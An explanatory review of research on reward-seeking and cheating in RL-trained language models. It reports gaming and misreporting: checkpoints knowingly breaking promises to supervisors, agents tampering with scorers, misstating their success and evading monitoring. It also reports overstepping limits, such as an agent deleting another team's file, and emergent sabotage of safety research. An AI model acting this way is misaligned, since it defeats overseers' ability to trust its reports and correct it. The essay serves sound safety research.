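The most worrying result comes from a test of honesty in which an agent has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, then finds that it can't finish its task without it. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

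| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards finishing | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by nearly 70. In one attempt, the late checkpoint's reasoning included the fact that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure, noted that the grader only runs unit tests, and described the plan as "explicit deception" before the checkpoint carried it out. Results were similar in a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

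The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing changed little, presumably because the model already acted as if this were true. Nearly all the change came from the copy that learned the grader rewards honesty. A developer who tested only that copy would see it keep its promise 91% of the time, with no sign that this depended on what it expected the grader to reward.

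The tasks are short and fairly simple, and the checkpoints come from a single training run. OpenAI's safety training might have reduced the effect, or it might have taught the model that graders reward honesty without making it rely less on the grader. Distinguishing these outcomes would require running the same kind of test on the finished model.

### No effect in Olmo 3

A December 2026 test did not find the same effect in Olmo 3, an open model family. Olmo's training may have produced less reward-seeking, or the test may have failed to detect it. Højmark and colleagues had warned about the second possibility. They had to revise their documents and training settings many times before the method worked reliably, and copies that could state the grader's preference when asked often failed to recall it during a task. A null result on a new model would be more convincing if the same documents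 produced a large gap in a version of that model deliberately trained to please graders.

*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that reward-seeking becomes more likely as RL covers more varied tasks. Working out what the grader rewards helps on every task, unlike a trick that works on only one kind of problem. A leading company's production run may therefore be varied enough for this effect to matter, even when a smaller open project's is not.

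Model families also differ in how readily they generalise cheating. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to induce cheating with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Fine-tuned gpt-oss models that cheated on one problem readily cheated on others, while Qwen 3 models tended not to.

According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, about three more weeks of RLVR roughly doubled how often a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model remarked that it was being evaluated. Such remarks had been rare in pretraining, had increased when the model learned from example answers, and had dropped sharply during DPO. This doesn't contradict the null result, because a model can notice a test without changing what it does.

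### What learning to cheat leads to

A model can cheat without being a reward-seeker. Composer's broken tool calls, for instance, could have been a narrow habit learned without any concept of a grader. The danger is that such habits might spread to behaviour unrelated to the original fault.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found that a model that learns to cheat in training can also start to misbehave in other ways. They gave a model documents or prompts describing ways to cheat, then trained it with RL on real coding environments from Anthropic's own training, where those methods worked. At about the same point in training as the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in ways that earned no reward in those environments, such as trying to sabotage safety research. Ordinary safety training on chat-style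 prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

Three measures helped: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model in the training prompt that cheating is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but cheating no longer means defying its developers, so it is less likely to learn defiance as well. Højmark and colleagues consider this a partial remedy and cite later work in which unwanted behaviour still spread.

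Researchers outside Anthropic have had mixed results. The UK AI Security Institute's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports wider misbehaviour in some runs with open models, including a 7-billion-parameter Olmo. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model learned to cheat through RL alone. It sometimes found new ways to cheat in unfamiliar environments but did not become more broadly misaligned. One difference is that the Anthropic model was first trained on documents about cheating, as was the Olmo model in its most misaligned runs. Such documents may teach a model what kind of AI cheats as well as how to cheat, in which case the harm depends partly on what the model was trained on before RL.

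### Rewarding good behaviour

If bad habits can spread from a narrow source, good ones might too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They replaced 5% of a model's usual RL data with invented conversations about health, law, engineering and other subjects. The reward favoured 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risks. For comparison, they trained a baseline model on only the usual data, using the same amount of computation.

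The new model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of safety and benefit, and its average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. A second version, in which the 5% consisted only of health conversations, still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On a coding test where a higher score means less cheating, it scored 0.400, compared with the baseline's 0.136.

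The reward seems to have mattered more than the conversations. When the team kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits, scores didn't improve significantly on any of the ten tests it checked, whereas the trait-based reward had improved scores on seven of them.

Part of the gain came from more refusals. The new model refused 23.9% of requests in the safety tests, up from 13.2%, and 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%. But on questions that both models answered, it scored higher in 19 of 20 tests.

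These results are good evidence that RL need not make models worse, but they don't show why the model behaves well. A model that seeks reward could have learned from the same training that graders now like honesty and caution, and could have applied this to tests in other subjects. Jagadeesh and colleagues tried to rule out a simpler version of this worry, that the model behaves well only when it recognises a test. It beat the baseline on 14 of 16 tests built from real user traffic, and the average gain on these tests was 3.6 points. The overall gain was larger, and some of it may come from recognising tests, though the tests also differ in content. The team accepts that its evidence doesn't rule this out.

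The new behaviour was also harder to override. When a prompt told the models to act as a bad medical adviser, the baseline's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the new model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. This is encouraging if the model has learned good values, but a reward-seeker that had learned that graders penalise bad advice might also resist the prompt.

### Which traits a training run selects

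Simple arithmetic shows how a rare way of thinking can take over during RL. Suppose a share p of the model's attempts involve reasoning about the grader, and those attempts earn on average D more reward than the rest. If training changes each attempt's probability in proportion to its advantage, as in the earlier example with four stories, then

change in p = step size × p × (1 − p) × D

With a step size of 1 and a D of 0.2, a trait present in 1% of attempts rises to about 1.2% after one update, while the same trait at 30% rises to 34.2%. Going from 1% to half of all attempts takes about 25 updates, and starting from one in a million takes only about 75. Making a trait rarer at the start therefore delays its spread surprisingly little if it keeps earning more reward. *Physics of RL* reaches the related result that enough variety in the training tasks can make reward-seeking dominate, however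 rare it is at first.

In practice, D combines several pressures. Some of it may come from faults in the grader that reward-seekers exploit and other models don't. Some may come from correct scores, if thinking about the grader helps a model notice what a vague task requires. Repairing the grader removes only the pressure that comes from its faults. Apollo's Trait Selection Decomposition, from December 2026, is a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A developer would need to know this before deciding what to repair.

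### How often current models cheat

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of the tracker's tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and the company keeps the scenarios private so that they stay out of training data. The scenarios span 11 environments, and each variant runs five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives further scores.

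| Model | Runs with cheating, averaged over scenarios |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

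The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be noise, and it shows that a capable agent need not cheat often. The low scores are harder to interpret individually. An average of 0.8% could mean that a model cheats very rarely in every scenario, or that it cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24, which would matter a great deal to a developer whose product resembled that one scenario.

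Cheating rates also depend on the task and on how closely testers look. Kouremetis (2026), *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on cybersecurity challenges and found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts. Two earlier audits had found it in 0.3% of logs from one such benchmark and in 3.4% of successful attempts. The strictest warning against cheating cut the overall rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. Asking models afterwards whether they cheated does little to help. Constantin (2026), *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in a UK government test cheated on cybersecurity tasks and most would not admit it.

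*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds known opportunities to cheat into coding tasks, so that a program can reliably detect when an agent takes one. This makes the count of cheating more trustworthy for those opportunities, though an agent may still find others. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real-world coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%.

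A model may also behave differently when it knows it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used an environment designed to tempt models into cheating and added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that a low cheating rate can partly reflect a model's skill at recognising tests.

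A reward-seeker that expects testers to penalise cheating would also get a low score on Gray Swan's test. To check for this, testers could adapt Højmark's method and run the scenarios on two copies of the model, one taught that graders reward results however the agent gets them, and the other that they penalise shortcuts. If both copies rarely cheated, the low rate would be much better evidence that the model follows its developers' intentions. Outside testers can't do this with a closed model such as GPT-6.2 Astra unless its developer lets them fine-tune copies. Højmark and colleagues also warn that future models may notice an implanted belief and hide how they would otherwise have acted on it.
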